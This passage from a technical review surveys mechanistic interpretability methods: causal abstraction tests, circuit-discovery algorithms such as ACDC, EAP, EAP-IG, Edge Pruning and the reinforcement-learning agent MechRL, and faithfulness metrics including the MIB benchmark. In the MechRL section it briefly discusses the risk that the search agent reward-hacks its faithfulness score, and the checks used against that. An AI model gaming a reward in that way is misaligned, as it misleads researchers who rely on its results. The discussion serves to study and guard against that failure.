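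Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They used DAS to look for the position signal in an MLP layer to which Wang and colleagues had attributed no significant role in the task. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference, where 100% would eliminate the model's preference for the right name. Patching the whole layer gave −8%, meaning it slightly strengthened that preference. Patching a single direction within the layer gave 46.7%. When they removed the part of that direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, the effect fell to 13.5%.

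They also tested a successful case, a direction in the residual stream at the same depth. It reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after the same correction. They expect the illusion to be common in MLP layers because the layer's final matrix compresses 3,072 numbers to 768. At least three quarters of the dimensions therefore have no effect on the layer's output, and these can contribute to misleading directions.

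In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion". They applied the proposed check to the third hidden value in the copying network, which everyone agrees is the right answer. Removing the part of its direction that the output ignores cut the patch's effect by 80%, so the output became 1.8 instead of 5. The check would therefore reject a correct explanation. They also argued that the IOI result was just a failed search. The directions found in MLP layers changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of trials, whereas Wu and colleagues had reached an IIA of around 85% in their own work on a larger model.

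The second objection is weaker than it looks. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter without changing the answer by itself, since three components that each removed half of the logit difference would together change it reliably. The first objection does show that their check can't be used as an automatic pass/fail test. They had themselves noted that the labels in the copying network depend on the choice of coordinates, although in a real transformer the equivalent change of coordinates would have to mix different components.

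Much of the remaining disagreement is about what an explanation is for. A direction that changes the model's output is useful for controlling the model even if it works through an inactive pathway, but then it doesn't explain what the model does when nobody intervenes. An automated search for the direction with the largest effect doesn't distinguish between these aims. However, the program can also run the comparison that suggested a problem here, between patching one direction and patching the whole layer.

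### When almost any algorithm fits

DAS looks for variables only along straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the alignment can be any reversible function. They proved that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves it:

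1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no information about the input is lost.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. Roughly, they require that a layer still contain all the information about the input, and that each possible answer have some activation there that produces it. A flexible enough alignment can then compute the algorithm's answer itself and write in an activation that produces it, so the network can pass the test even though the alignment did the computation.

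The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested a simple IOI algorithm on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest had learned the task, but with a flexible alignment, even randomly initialized models of every size reached an IIA of 100%. The 410-million-parameter model began to master the task around training step 3,000, yet the most flexible alignment gave nearly perfect IIA from the start. With alignments limited to straight directions, IIA rose roughly in step with the model's ability and approached 100% only when the model was fully trained.

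The proof shows only that a perfect alignment exists. Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting, and it doesn't guarantee anything about new inputs. However, they calculated IIA on held-out examples, so simple memorization of the training examples can't explain the scores. On a small network that compares pairs of vectors, IIA for one of three algorithms stayed near 50% with every kind of alignment. After further experiments, they attributed this to a flexible alignment that still lacked capacity.

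Allowing only straight directions makes the test harder to pass, but it assumes that networks store information this way, and there is evidence that they don't always do so. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because a restricted test may miss what the network does, while an unrestricted one can find an algorithm in a network with random weights. IIA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how flexible the alignment was and how well an untrained network scores with it, both of which a program can provide.

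### How many explanations can pass

Many explanations can pass even strict tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list all or nearly all of the possible explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They first searched for circuits by running each possible part of the network on its own, and found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly. They then tried to describe the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of about 536 consistent descriptions per circuit. They also tested the reverse approach, starting from the algorithm, with only two ways of building XOR from simpler gates. Both algorithms fitted the network with an IIA of 100%, at 159 places in total.

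As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one description. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

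These counts probably overstate the problem for language models. A two-input gate has only four possible noise-free inputs, so its behavior can rule out few explanations, and the search counts two circuits separately even if they differ by a single connection. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might be different, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish should have to show why. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

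When two explanations fit the same test results, whether we need to choose between them depends on the purpose. Physicists don't have to choose between two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities, because both make the same predictions. But two explanations of a language model may agree on every tested prompt and disagree on the next one, and anyone using them to judge whether the model is safe would need to know which to believe.

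Work from 2026 responds mainly by asking researchers to claim less or state their assumptions. *Position* (2026) lists assumptions that usually go unstated in patching studies, including that the chosen components account for every causal pathway, that patching doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit, and that the metric reflects the property of interest. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) frames the problem as finding out what the evidence can rule out. On this view, researchers who find 85 working circuits should report what those circuits share instead of picking one. That result would be more defensible, but finding it requires having many of the alternative circuits, and nobody can list them all for a large model.

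### What a script can do alone

Once someone has chosen the hypothesis, inputs and metric, a script can do the rest, including patching every head in both directions, comparing kinds of ablation, calculating IIA on new examples and repeating the procedure on an untrained network. These controls catch some of the failures above and don't require knowing what the prompts mean.

A script can sometimes get its inputs without human help as well. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The data for these models already pairs an answer people preferred with one they didn't, so the library uses each pair as the clean and counterfactual inputs. But the two answers can differ in length, tone and accuracy at once, so a successful patch shows only that a component responds to some difference between them, and someone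 still has to work out which one.

The hypothesis is the hardest part to supply. DAS can search for where a network stores a variable, but only after somebody has proposed the variable. In Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, researchers who had used causal abstraction wrote that they had to figure out which alignments to test, and that they could miss existing structure by testing the wrong ones. Méloux and colleagues found no systematic method for choosing candidate algorithms. Even for XOR, they counted 56 formulas that a network with three layers of gates could implement. Nobody has a list of candidate algorithms for most of what a language model does.

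## Algorithms that find circuits

Once a researcher has chosen a behavior, the prompts and a metric, finding the circuit is a search problem. GPT-2 Small's graph has 158 nodes, made up of the input, the attention heads, the MLP layers and the output logits. Each head's query, key and value can receive separate edges. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Any subset of these edges could be the circuit, so there are 2^32,491 candidates, a number with 9,781 digits.

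To test a candidate, a program applies resample ablation to every edge outside the circuit, using values from the counterfactual prompt. A head's clean output can then reach one later component while another receives the counterfactual version. The program then compares the circuit's predictions with the full model's, usually by *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler):

KL = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)

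Here p is the probability that the full model assigns to a token, and q is the probability that the circuit assigns to it. The sum is zero if the two agree on every token and grows as they diverge. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) states the goal as finding the circuit with the lowest average KL among those that leave out at least a chosen share of the edges. There are too many such circuits to try them all, so every algorithm takes a shortcut.

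### ACDC: one edge at a time

Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, copies what researchers had been doing by hand. It starts with the whole graph and works backward from the output. At each node, it tests the incoming edges in turn:

1. Remove the edge temporarily and run the model on all the prompts.
2. Calculate how much the KL has risen.
3. If the rise is below a chosen threshold, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, put it back.

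Suppose that a tiny model has three heads, A, B and C, each with one edge to the output, and that they produce the logit difference as follows:

logit difference = 3 × min(A, 1) + B + 0.1 × C

The term min(A, 1) stops increasing once A reaches 1. On the clean prompt, A is 2 and B and C are both 1, so the logit difference is 3 + 1 + 0.1 = 4.1. On the counterfactual prompt, all three are 0. For simplicity, this example tests the drop in logit difference instead of the rise in KL, with a threshold of 0.5. Removing C's edge lowers the logit difference from 4.1 to 4.0. This drop of 0.1 is below the threshold, so ACDC deletes the edge. Removing B's edge would lower it by 1.0 and removing A's would lower it by 3.0, so ACDC keeps both.

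ACDC's best-known success on a real model is the Greater-Than task, where GPT-2 Small reads "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should continue with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

ACDC's main drawback is that it is slow, since it has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Bhaskar and colleagues found that ACDC took 18,783 seconds, or more than five hours, to run on IOI with 200 examples on one H100 graphics processor, and more than twice as long with 400. It would take even longer on CodeLlama-13B, a coding model with 13 billion parameters, which has 3.88 million edges and is slower to run.

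ACDC also never reconsiders a deletion. If either of two edges is enough for the behavior, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and then keeps the other. The order of testing can therefore change the circuit, as Conmy and colleagues saw in one of their experiments. The circuit also depends on the metric. On the IOI task, ACDC failed to recover the negative name movers when it used the logit difference, and with KL divergence it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

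Two further tests used small transformers that a tool called Tracr had compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC did poorly on both when it replaced activations with counterfactual ones, but recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. The researchers could tell which setting worked because they knew the correct circuits, but someone studying a new behavior wouldn't have a known circuit to compare against.

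### Edge attribution patching: all edges at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the thousands of separate runs with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses gradients, which measure how fast the metric changes when an activation changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the size of the real change gives a first-order, or straight-line, estimate of what removing the edge would do:

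estimated effect = (counterfactual value − clean value) × gradient at the clean value

The values are vectors, so the multiplication is a dot product. One forward pass on each prompt, clean and counterfactual, supplies the values for every component. A single backward pass, which developers also use to train networks, supplies the gradients. A component adds up everything it receives, so all the edges into the same input share one gradient. Three passes per pair of prompts can therefore score all 32,491 edges. The program ranks the edges by the absolute value of the estimate and keeps as many as the user asks for.

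EAP took 21 seconds in the timing test where ACDC took more than five hours. Syed and colleagues also reported that, averaged over three tasks, EAP matched circuits found by hand better than ACDC did. This was surprising because EAP only approximates the test that ACDC carries out, and does so poorly. In a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP's estimates accounted for 27% of the variation in the measured effects. Syed and colleagues suggested using EAP to discard most of the edges and ACDC to check the rest, which did better than EAP alone on that task.

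The three-head model shows how a straight-line estimate can fail. On the clean prompt, A is 2, which is so high that a slight change in it doesn't affect the logit difference. Its gradient is therefore 0, and EAP estimates that removing its edge would have no effect, but removing it would lower the logit difference by 3. This problem is called *saturation*. If the user asked for two edges, EAP would return B and C, and the logit difference would fall from 4.1 to 1.1.

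Edge attribution patching (EAP) fails when the metric is KL divergence, because it gives every edge a score of zero. EAP takes its gradients from the unmodified model, where KL divergence compares the model with itself. The divergence is therefore at its minimum of zero, where all its gradients are also zero.

Hanna and colleagues addressed both problems in 2024 with EAP-IG, where IG stands for *integrated gradients*. Instead of using only the gradient on the clean prompt, it averages gradients from several inputs between the counterfactual and the clean one:

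estimated effect = (counterfactual value − clean value) × average gradient over the blended inputs

Nobody can write a sentence that is 40% one prompt and 60% another, so the program blends the vectors that represent the tokens. Hanna and colleagues found five blends sufficient. If A rises in proportion to the blend, its five values are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is 3 at the first two and 0 at the others, which gives an average of 1.2. Multiplying by the change in A, from 2 to 0, gives −2.4. The ranking is now correct:

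| Edge | Real effect of removal | EAP estimate | EAP-IG estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to output | −3.0 | 0 | −2.4 |
| B to output | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| C to output | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The difference was large on some real tasks. In subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 Small reads a phrase such as "The keys on the cabinet" and should continue with "are" instead of "is". EAP's circuits for this task were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP undervalued the edge from the input to the first MLP layer. When Hanna and colleagues selected 100 or 200 edges and then removed those that were cut off from the input or output, no edges remained. EAP-IG avoided this by ranking the edge to the first MLP layer highly.

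On IOI, however, EAP and EAP-IG circuits both leveled off at about 60% of the model's logit difference, while circuits chosen by patching each edge and measuring the effect quickly passed 80%. EAP-IG didn't consistently have smaller errors than EAP. Its ranking agreed better with patching mostly among the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

### Learning a mask over the edges

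Scoring edges separately ignores how they work together. Bhaskar and colleagues' method, Edge Pruning, adjusts all of them at the same time. It gives every edge a *mask*, a number z between 0 and 1 that controls what passes along the edge:

value received = z × clean value + (1 − z) × counterfactual value

The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to reduce the KL divergence. A penalty pushes the circuit toward a target size, and at the end the program rounds each mask to 0 or 1. Each component may receive a different mixture of earlier outputs, so the program has to store those outputs separately instead of just their sum, which takes more memory.

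Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, using circuits that left out about 96.6% of the edges:

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time, 200 examples | KL, 100,000 examples | Time, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | too slow to run | too slow to run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

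Picking one of the two names at random would give a KL of about 0.69, so at this size the ACDC and EAP circuits were worse than guessing. Edge Pruning also recovered the correct circuits in two Tracr models.

Bhaskar and colleagues' method was the first of these to work on a much larger model. Using 32 H100 processors, they searched CodeLlama-13B for the circuit that evaluates expressions such as "(not False) and True". With only an instruction in the prompt, the circuit they found had 1,041 edges and was right 79.25% of the time, compared with 82% for the full model. But the circuit and the model agreed on only 90% of the prompts, even though there were just two possible answers. The researchers could examine only a small region of the circuit by hand.

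Learning a mask can also produce a circuit where none exists. Conmy and colleagues tested subnetwork probing, an earlier mask-based method, on a network they had reset to remove what it had learned. All the methods did better on the trained network, but subnetwork probing still made some progress on the reset one, and the researchers judged it somewhat more likely than ACDC to find circuits that don't exist.

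### Faster searches and more options

Some recent work reduces the time and memory that older algorithms need without changing what they search for. ACDC tests only one edge at a time, so the program in *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) stores the attention head at the start of that edge in 32-bit numbers and the other heads in 8-bit numbers. The 8-bit numbers take less memory and are faster to process. This cut an ACDC run on GPT-2 and IOI from 99 minutes to 21, and memory use by about a third.

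Accuracy here means how well the search separated the published circuit's edges from all others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. PAHQ lowered ACDC's score only from 0.98 to 0.96. Storing everything in 8-bit numbers lowered it to 0.53, because rounding erased the small differences that ACDC needs to detect. EAP scored about 0.7, and ACDC was ahead on average over the same three tasks on which Syed and colleagues had ranked EAP first, so the earlier ranking looks unreliable. PAHQ does little for EAP, which scores many edges at once, and it doesn't reduce the number of runs ACDC needs.

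Researchers also have more algorithms to choose from. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a software library that includes thirteen, with EAP-IG as the recommended default. One variant, EAP-GP, replaces the straight line between the two inputs with a path that adapts to the model, and takes about twice as much compute. Seth and colleagues have tested six of the thirteen on several model families and the other seven only on GPT-2 and IOI.

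### Reinforcement learning: MechRL

All these algorithms start from scratch for each new behavior. *MechRL*, from May 2026, tests whether a program can learn to search and then apply that skill to behaviors it hasn't seen. The program, called an agent, is a small neural network that decides which edges to cut from GPT-2 Small's graph. It learns by reinforcement learning, improving through trial and error to earn a numerical reward.

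The full graph is too large for the agent, so EAP-IG first selects the 3,000 highest-scoring edges. For each edge, the agent sees its EAP-IG score and rank, which layers it connects and whether it is still present. At every step, it can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut all the remaining edges out of one component, or stop. Cuts are permanent. After each one, the program runs GPT-2 Small and calculates the circuit's faithfulness:

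f = 1 − KL / KL with every edge cut

A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. The reward for a step is the resulting change in this score:

score = (1 − edges kept / 3,000) − 5 × max(0, target − f)

The target is the faithfulness of the original 3,000 edges. Cutting 30 of them earns the agent 0.01, but if this pushes faithfulness 0.01 below the target, the agent loses 0.05. The agent does best by cutting edges until the loss from further cuts would exceed the gain.

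The agent trained on twelve tasks, four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and completing Python documentation. It was then frozen and tested on seven new behaviors, including subject–verb agreement, acronyms and simple syllogisms. The frozen agent reached a faithfulness of 0.997 on choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, but only 0.826 on one type of syllogism, where it kept 1,175 edges. After brief extra training on each behavior, faithfulness ranged from 0.89 to 0.995 and circuits had between 290 and 700 edges. Agents that started from scratch trained more than twice as long and still produced circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times larger. This is good evidence that the agent had learned something general about pruning.

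An agent that optimizes a faithfulness score might also learn to exploit the score, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *MechRL* uses three checks to look for this:

- **Recovery** tests whether the circuit includes the components that people had previously identified. For the six new behaviors where such a list exists, the circuits included 42 of 44 components.
- **Necessity** tests whether the behavior disappears when the circuit is removed from the full model. Faithfulness fell to between −0.05 and 0.04 on all seven behaviors.
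- **Specificity** tests whether a random set of the same number of edges would do as well. The random sets scored 0.00 every time.

These checks rule out some failures but are easy to pass. The complete graph would pass the first two, since it includes every known component and removing it would end any behavior. A circuit with several hundred edges among 158 nodes is also likely to include some of the known components by chance. Random edges are a weak comparison because few of them will form a working path from the input to the output.

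A harder test compares the agent's circuit with the same number of EAP-IG's highest-ranked edges. The agent's circuit was at least as faithful on nine of ten behaviors, so the agent wasn't simply copying the ranking. *MechRL* attributes this to a weak correlation between EAP-IG scores and real effects, citing Hanna and colleagues, but they reported correlations above 0.8. Syed and colleagues found the weak correlation, for EAP.

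ACDC still found smaller circuits on nine of the ten behaviors. Four of them show the range, with every circuit reaching a faithfulness of at least 0.9:

| Behavior | ACDC | EAP-IG, greedy selection | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 84 edges | 100 edges | 464 edges |
| IOI | 211 edges | 1,000 edges | 1,123 edges |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 edges | 700 edges | 440 edges |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 edges | 2,000 edges | 700 edges |

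The agent needs about 2,500 runs of GPT-2 Small per behavior, while ACDC needed between 3,401 and 19,940, with an average of about 8,300 over the ten behaviors. But training the agent took about 600,000 runs, so it would have to search for roughly 100 circuits before it saved any runs overall. The extra training adds about 40,000 runs per behavior, and with it the agent would always need more runs than ACDC. The author doesn't claim a saving and presents the result as evidence that a program can learn to search.

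EAP-IG's initial selection also limits what the agent can find. The author left out *induction*, continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, because a faithful circuit for it needed a starting set of about 16,000 edges. The author tested only GPT-2 Small, and larger models would make the problem worse.

### What people still supply

These searches use patching, gradients and optimization, and none needs a language model to carry it out. Even MechRL's agent is a small network that takes scores and layer numbers as input, but not the prompts.

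As with the causal tests, a person still has to supply the behavior, the prompts and the metric, and also decide how small the circuit should be. They control its size with a threshold in ACDC, the number of edges to keep in EAP, and a target share of edges to remove in Edge Pruning. In MechRL, the reward determines how much faithfulness the agent may give up for a smaller circuit. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance, but another team could reasonably set a different limit and get a different circuit.

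Preparing the prompts takes the most work. Most of the algorithms need a counterfactual version of every clean prompt, and Seth and colleagues say that circuit search has largely been limited to a few standard tasks because good pairs are hard to write. CircuitKIT can build the pairs from a dataset, using a template the user supplies. It also includes IBCircuit and CD-T, which need only clean prompts. IBCircuit learns a mask, while CD-T splits each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts and follows both through the model. These options reduce the number of prompts someone has to write, but a person still has to decide which examples represent the behavior.

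## Scoring how faithful a circuit is

A search algorithm needs a score to select which edges to keep, and researchers need one to decide whether to believe the result. Wang and colleagues judged their IOI circuit by three criteria: it should do the task about as well as the full model (*faithfulness*), include everything the model uses for the task (*completeness*), and contain nothing superfluous (*minimality*).

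They expressed each criterion as a gap between two measurements. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model, C the circuit, v one of its components, and K any group of its other components:

faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small

completeness: |F(M without K) − F(C without K)| should be small for every K

minimality: |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)| should be large for at least one K

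In the completeness test, K can be any group of components in the circuit. The backup name movers show why it is useful to remove K. A circuit that lacked them could still be faithful, because the ordinary name movers account for most of the performance. But if a researcher removed the ordinary name movers from both the circuit and the full model, the model would partly recover and the circuit wouldn't, so the test would expose the omission. Similarly, removing a backup head from the circuit changes little until the ordinary name movers are gone too.

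A circuit of 26 heads has 2^26, or about 67 million, possible groups K, so nobody tests them all. Automated evaluations mostly measure faithfulness and use the circuit's size as a substitute for minimality. They usually put faithfulness on a common scale:

normalized faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0, ablating everything lowers it to 0.5, and the circuit alone gives 3.2. The normalized faithfulness is (3.2 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.77. Dividing 3.2 by 4.0 would give 0.80, but that credits the circuit with the 0.5 that remains even when everything is ablated.

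This scale has no upper or lower limit. A circuit that left out the negative name movers might reach 4.7, which gives a score of 1.2. A score above 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer more strongly than the model does, so it matches the model less well than a circuit that scores exactly 1. A circuit that included the negative name movers but left out the ordinary ones might score −0.1, because it reaches only 0.15, less than with everything ablated.

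### The MIB benchmark

Teams used to test their search algorithms on different tasks with different formulas. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuit track covers four tasks: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and grade-school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The benchmark specifies the counterfactual prompts, because changing them changes what the circuit has to do. It also has a private test set, which for IOI contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

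Larger circuits tend to be more faithful, so comparing one circuit from each method would partly compare their sizes. MIB instead measures normalized faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and plots it against size. Two scores summarize the curve:

CPR = area under the curve

CMD = area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1

Higher is better for the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), while 0 is best for the integrated circuit–model distance (CMD). If circuits of every size scored 1.2 instead of 1, CPR would improve from 1 to 1.2, but CMD would worsen from 0 to 0.2. CPR suits researchers who want to find the components that help with a task, while CMD suits those who want to explain what the model does, including its mistakes.

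The difference can be large. On IOI in Gemma-2 2B, EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.20, so averaged over all circuit sizes, its circuits preferred the right name about three times as strongly as the model did. The same method had an excellent CMD of 0.04, because Mueller and colleagues selected edges differently for each score. They used the edges with the highest positive effects for CPR and those with the largest effects in either direction for CMD.

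*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalizes methods that correctly detect strong negative components, because including these components early lowers the faithfulness of small circuits. This is a fair complaint about comparing methods, but leaving those components out would describe the model less accurately.

CMD is also a poor measure of the small circuits that researchers most want, because it weights each circuit by the range of sizes it represents, and small circuits represent a narrow range. Suppose a method's circuits recovered nothing up to 2% of the edges and everything from 5% upward. Its CMD would be about 0.03, the same as EAP-IG's on GPT-2 Small, even though its 2% circuit would be useless to a researcher.

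Competition on the benchmark has brought modest progress. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight methods from three teams. One team averaged the edge scores of several search methods and raised CPR for IOI in GPT-2 Small from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. Another dropped edges whose effect was positive on some samples of prompts and negative on others. This lowered CMD on the same task from 0.03 to 0.02, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 the method's CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also uses CMD to compare methods, but notes that MIB's circuits consist of whole heads and MLP layers, a coarser setting than in its other experiments.

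None of these scores shows whether a method found the right edges. To test that, Mueller and colleagues trained one extra model to do IOI with a circuit they had chosen. They then calculated AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge outside it. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing gives about 0.5.

| Method | CMD on IOI, GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | AUROC, known circuit (higher is better) |
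|---|---|---|
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| EAP, counterfactual ablation | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Patching every edge, the slow method that the others approximate, did best on GPT-2 Small but worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that measuring edges one at a time doesn't predict the effect of removing many at once. The columns describe different models, and one known circuit is little evidence, but a low CMD on the other models was a poor guide to which method would find that circuit.

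### One circuit, several scores

The same circuit can get different faithfulness scores depending on how researchers run the test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identified six choices in the test's design, including whether to ablate whole components or single edges, what value to replace them with, and which token positions to ablate. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made all the same choices.

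Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. They described the circuit as a set of edges but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages. When Miller and colleagues used counterfactual activations instead of averages, the circuit recovered less. When they ablated single edges, the median recovery was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues concluded that the ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform, so a faithfulness score is meaningless without a description of the test.

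Whether a circuit is evaluated by edges or by components can matter more than which algorithm found it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *edge-level* evaluation, which keeps only the edges the algorithm selected, from *source-level* evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. An attention head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small has 409 outgoing edges, so if an algorithm selects one, source-level evaluation also keeps the other 408. In the paper's experiments, source-level evaluation raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

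Some researchers skip the score and count how many components a new circuit shares with a published one. Hanna and colleagues argued against this in 2024, and Seth and colleagues give a clear example of the problem. Seth and colleagues ran six algorithms on IOI in GPT-2 Small and compared each circuit's 15 highest-scoring components with 15 heads from the published circuit. EAP-GP found ten of the heads, more than any other algorithm, but its circuit recovered only 22% of the behavior when everything else was set to zero. CD-T found none of the heads, and its circuit recovered 100%.

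Twelve of CD-T's fifteen components were MLP layers, whose role Wang and colleagues had left to future work, so the lack of overlap may partly reflect a gap in the published circuit. Overlap is still useful for checking whether two methods give the same account, but it can't show that either account is faithful.

### When a worse circuit scores higher

Even after researchers settle on one test and one circuit size, they would still want to know whether a better score means a better circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, using four tasks with published circuits and ten small models built with known circuits. They call the four tasks the "Human suite" because people had identified those circuits. No human judges took part in the scoring.

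For each task, the study ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP (which learns a mask) up to 30 times each and made every circuit the same size. It scored the circuits by KL divergence on 100 prompts. On another 100 prompts, it measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model, whether or not that answer was correct. For Greater-Than, it instead measured how often the circuit gave a valid year. In any pair, the "worse" circuit is the one that did less well on this second set, which doesn't necessarily mean it has the wrong mechanism. A pair is *misranked* if the worse circuit has the better KL score.

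The table shows the results for the Human suite. The average loss is how many percentage points lower the worse circuit scored on the second set of prompts, counting only misranked pairs.

| Search method | Misranked, resample ablation | Average loss | Misranked, zero ablation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
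| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

The rates under resample ablation sound worse than they are. Each circuit was tested on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a one-point loss means that three of 300 answers changed. Many of the misranked pairs were nearly tied. KL divergence also measures something slightly different from whether the answer changes, because a tiny change in probabilities can flip an answer when two names are almost equally likely, while a larger change elsewhere may not.

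Zero ablation is a more serious problem. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues swapped some components of the published circuits for others to make variants of the same size. On Greater-Than, zero ablation misranked 53.4% of the pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points, compared with 4.4% and 1.2 points for resample ablation. Replacing KL with the logit difference or the difference in probabilities didn't solve the problem.

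Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to *context distortion*. A circuit's components normally receive inputs from the rest of the model, and ablation replaces many of those inputs. A circuit can then score well because it works well with the replacement inputs, rather than because it captures what the model normally does. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored the full model's activations on some connections outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, at least one such restoration gave the better circuit the better score, and the correction also held on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

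This supports their explanation, but they tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and the result would be weaker evidence if the same procedure could reverse correct rankings as easily. The procedure also doesn't provide a better score because, as they point out, the restored activations may contain information that the circuit couldn't have computed on its own. Their measure of which circuit is better also relies on resample ablation, because a circuit can't run without something in place of the rest of the model.

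### Different prompts, different circuits

A circuit can also change when the prompts do, but this does not necessarily mean that the model uses a different mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task in which the model reads a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue with "D". They divided the vocabulary into four bands, from rare to common tokens, and added a control condition with a natural mixture. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

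The circuits from different bands had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges that appeared in only one band's circuits also helped on the other bands. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands made no reliable difference. Repeated runs on the same band also gave different circuits, so much of the variation came from the search.

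They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components. The circuits in these models differed in both edges and behavior. The negative result on copying is therefore credible, though it doesn't rule out differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

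In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found the opposite problem, a single faithful circuit that combined two mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with an entity-binding task, where the model reads that a key is in box D and a rose is in box C, then has to say what box D contains. The table shows the normalized faithfulness of circuits that EAP-IG found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with 5% of the model's edges.

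| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

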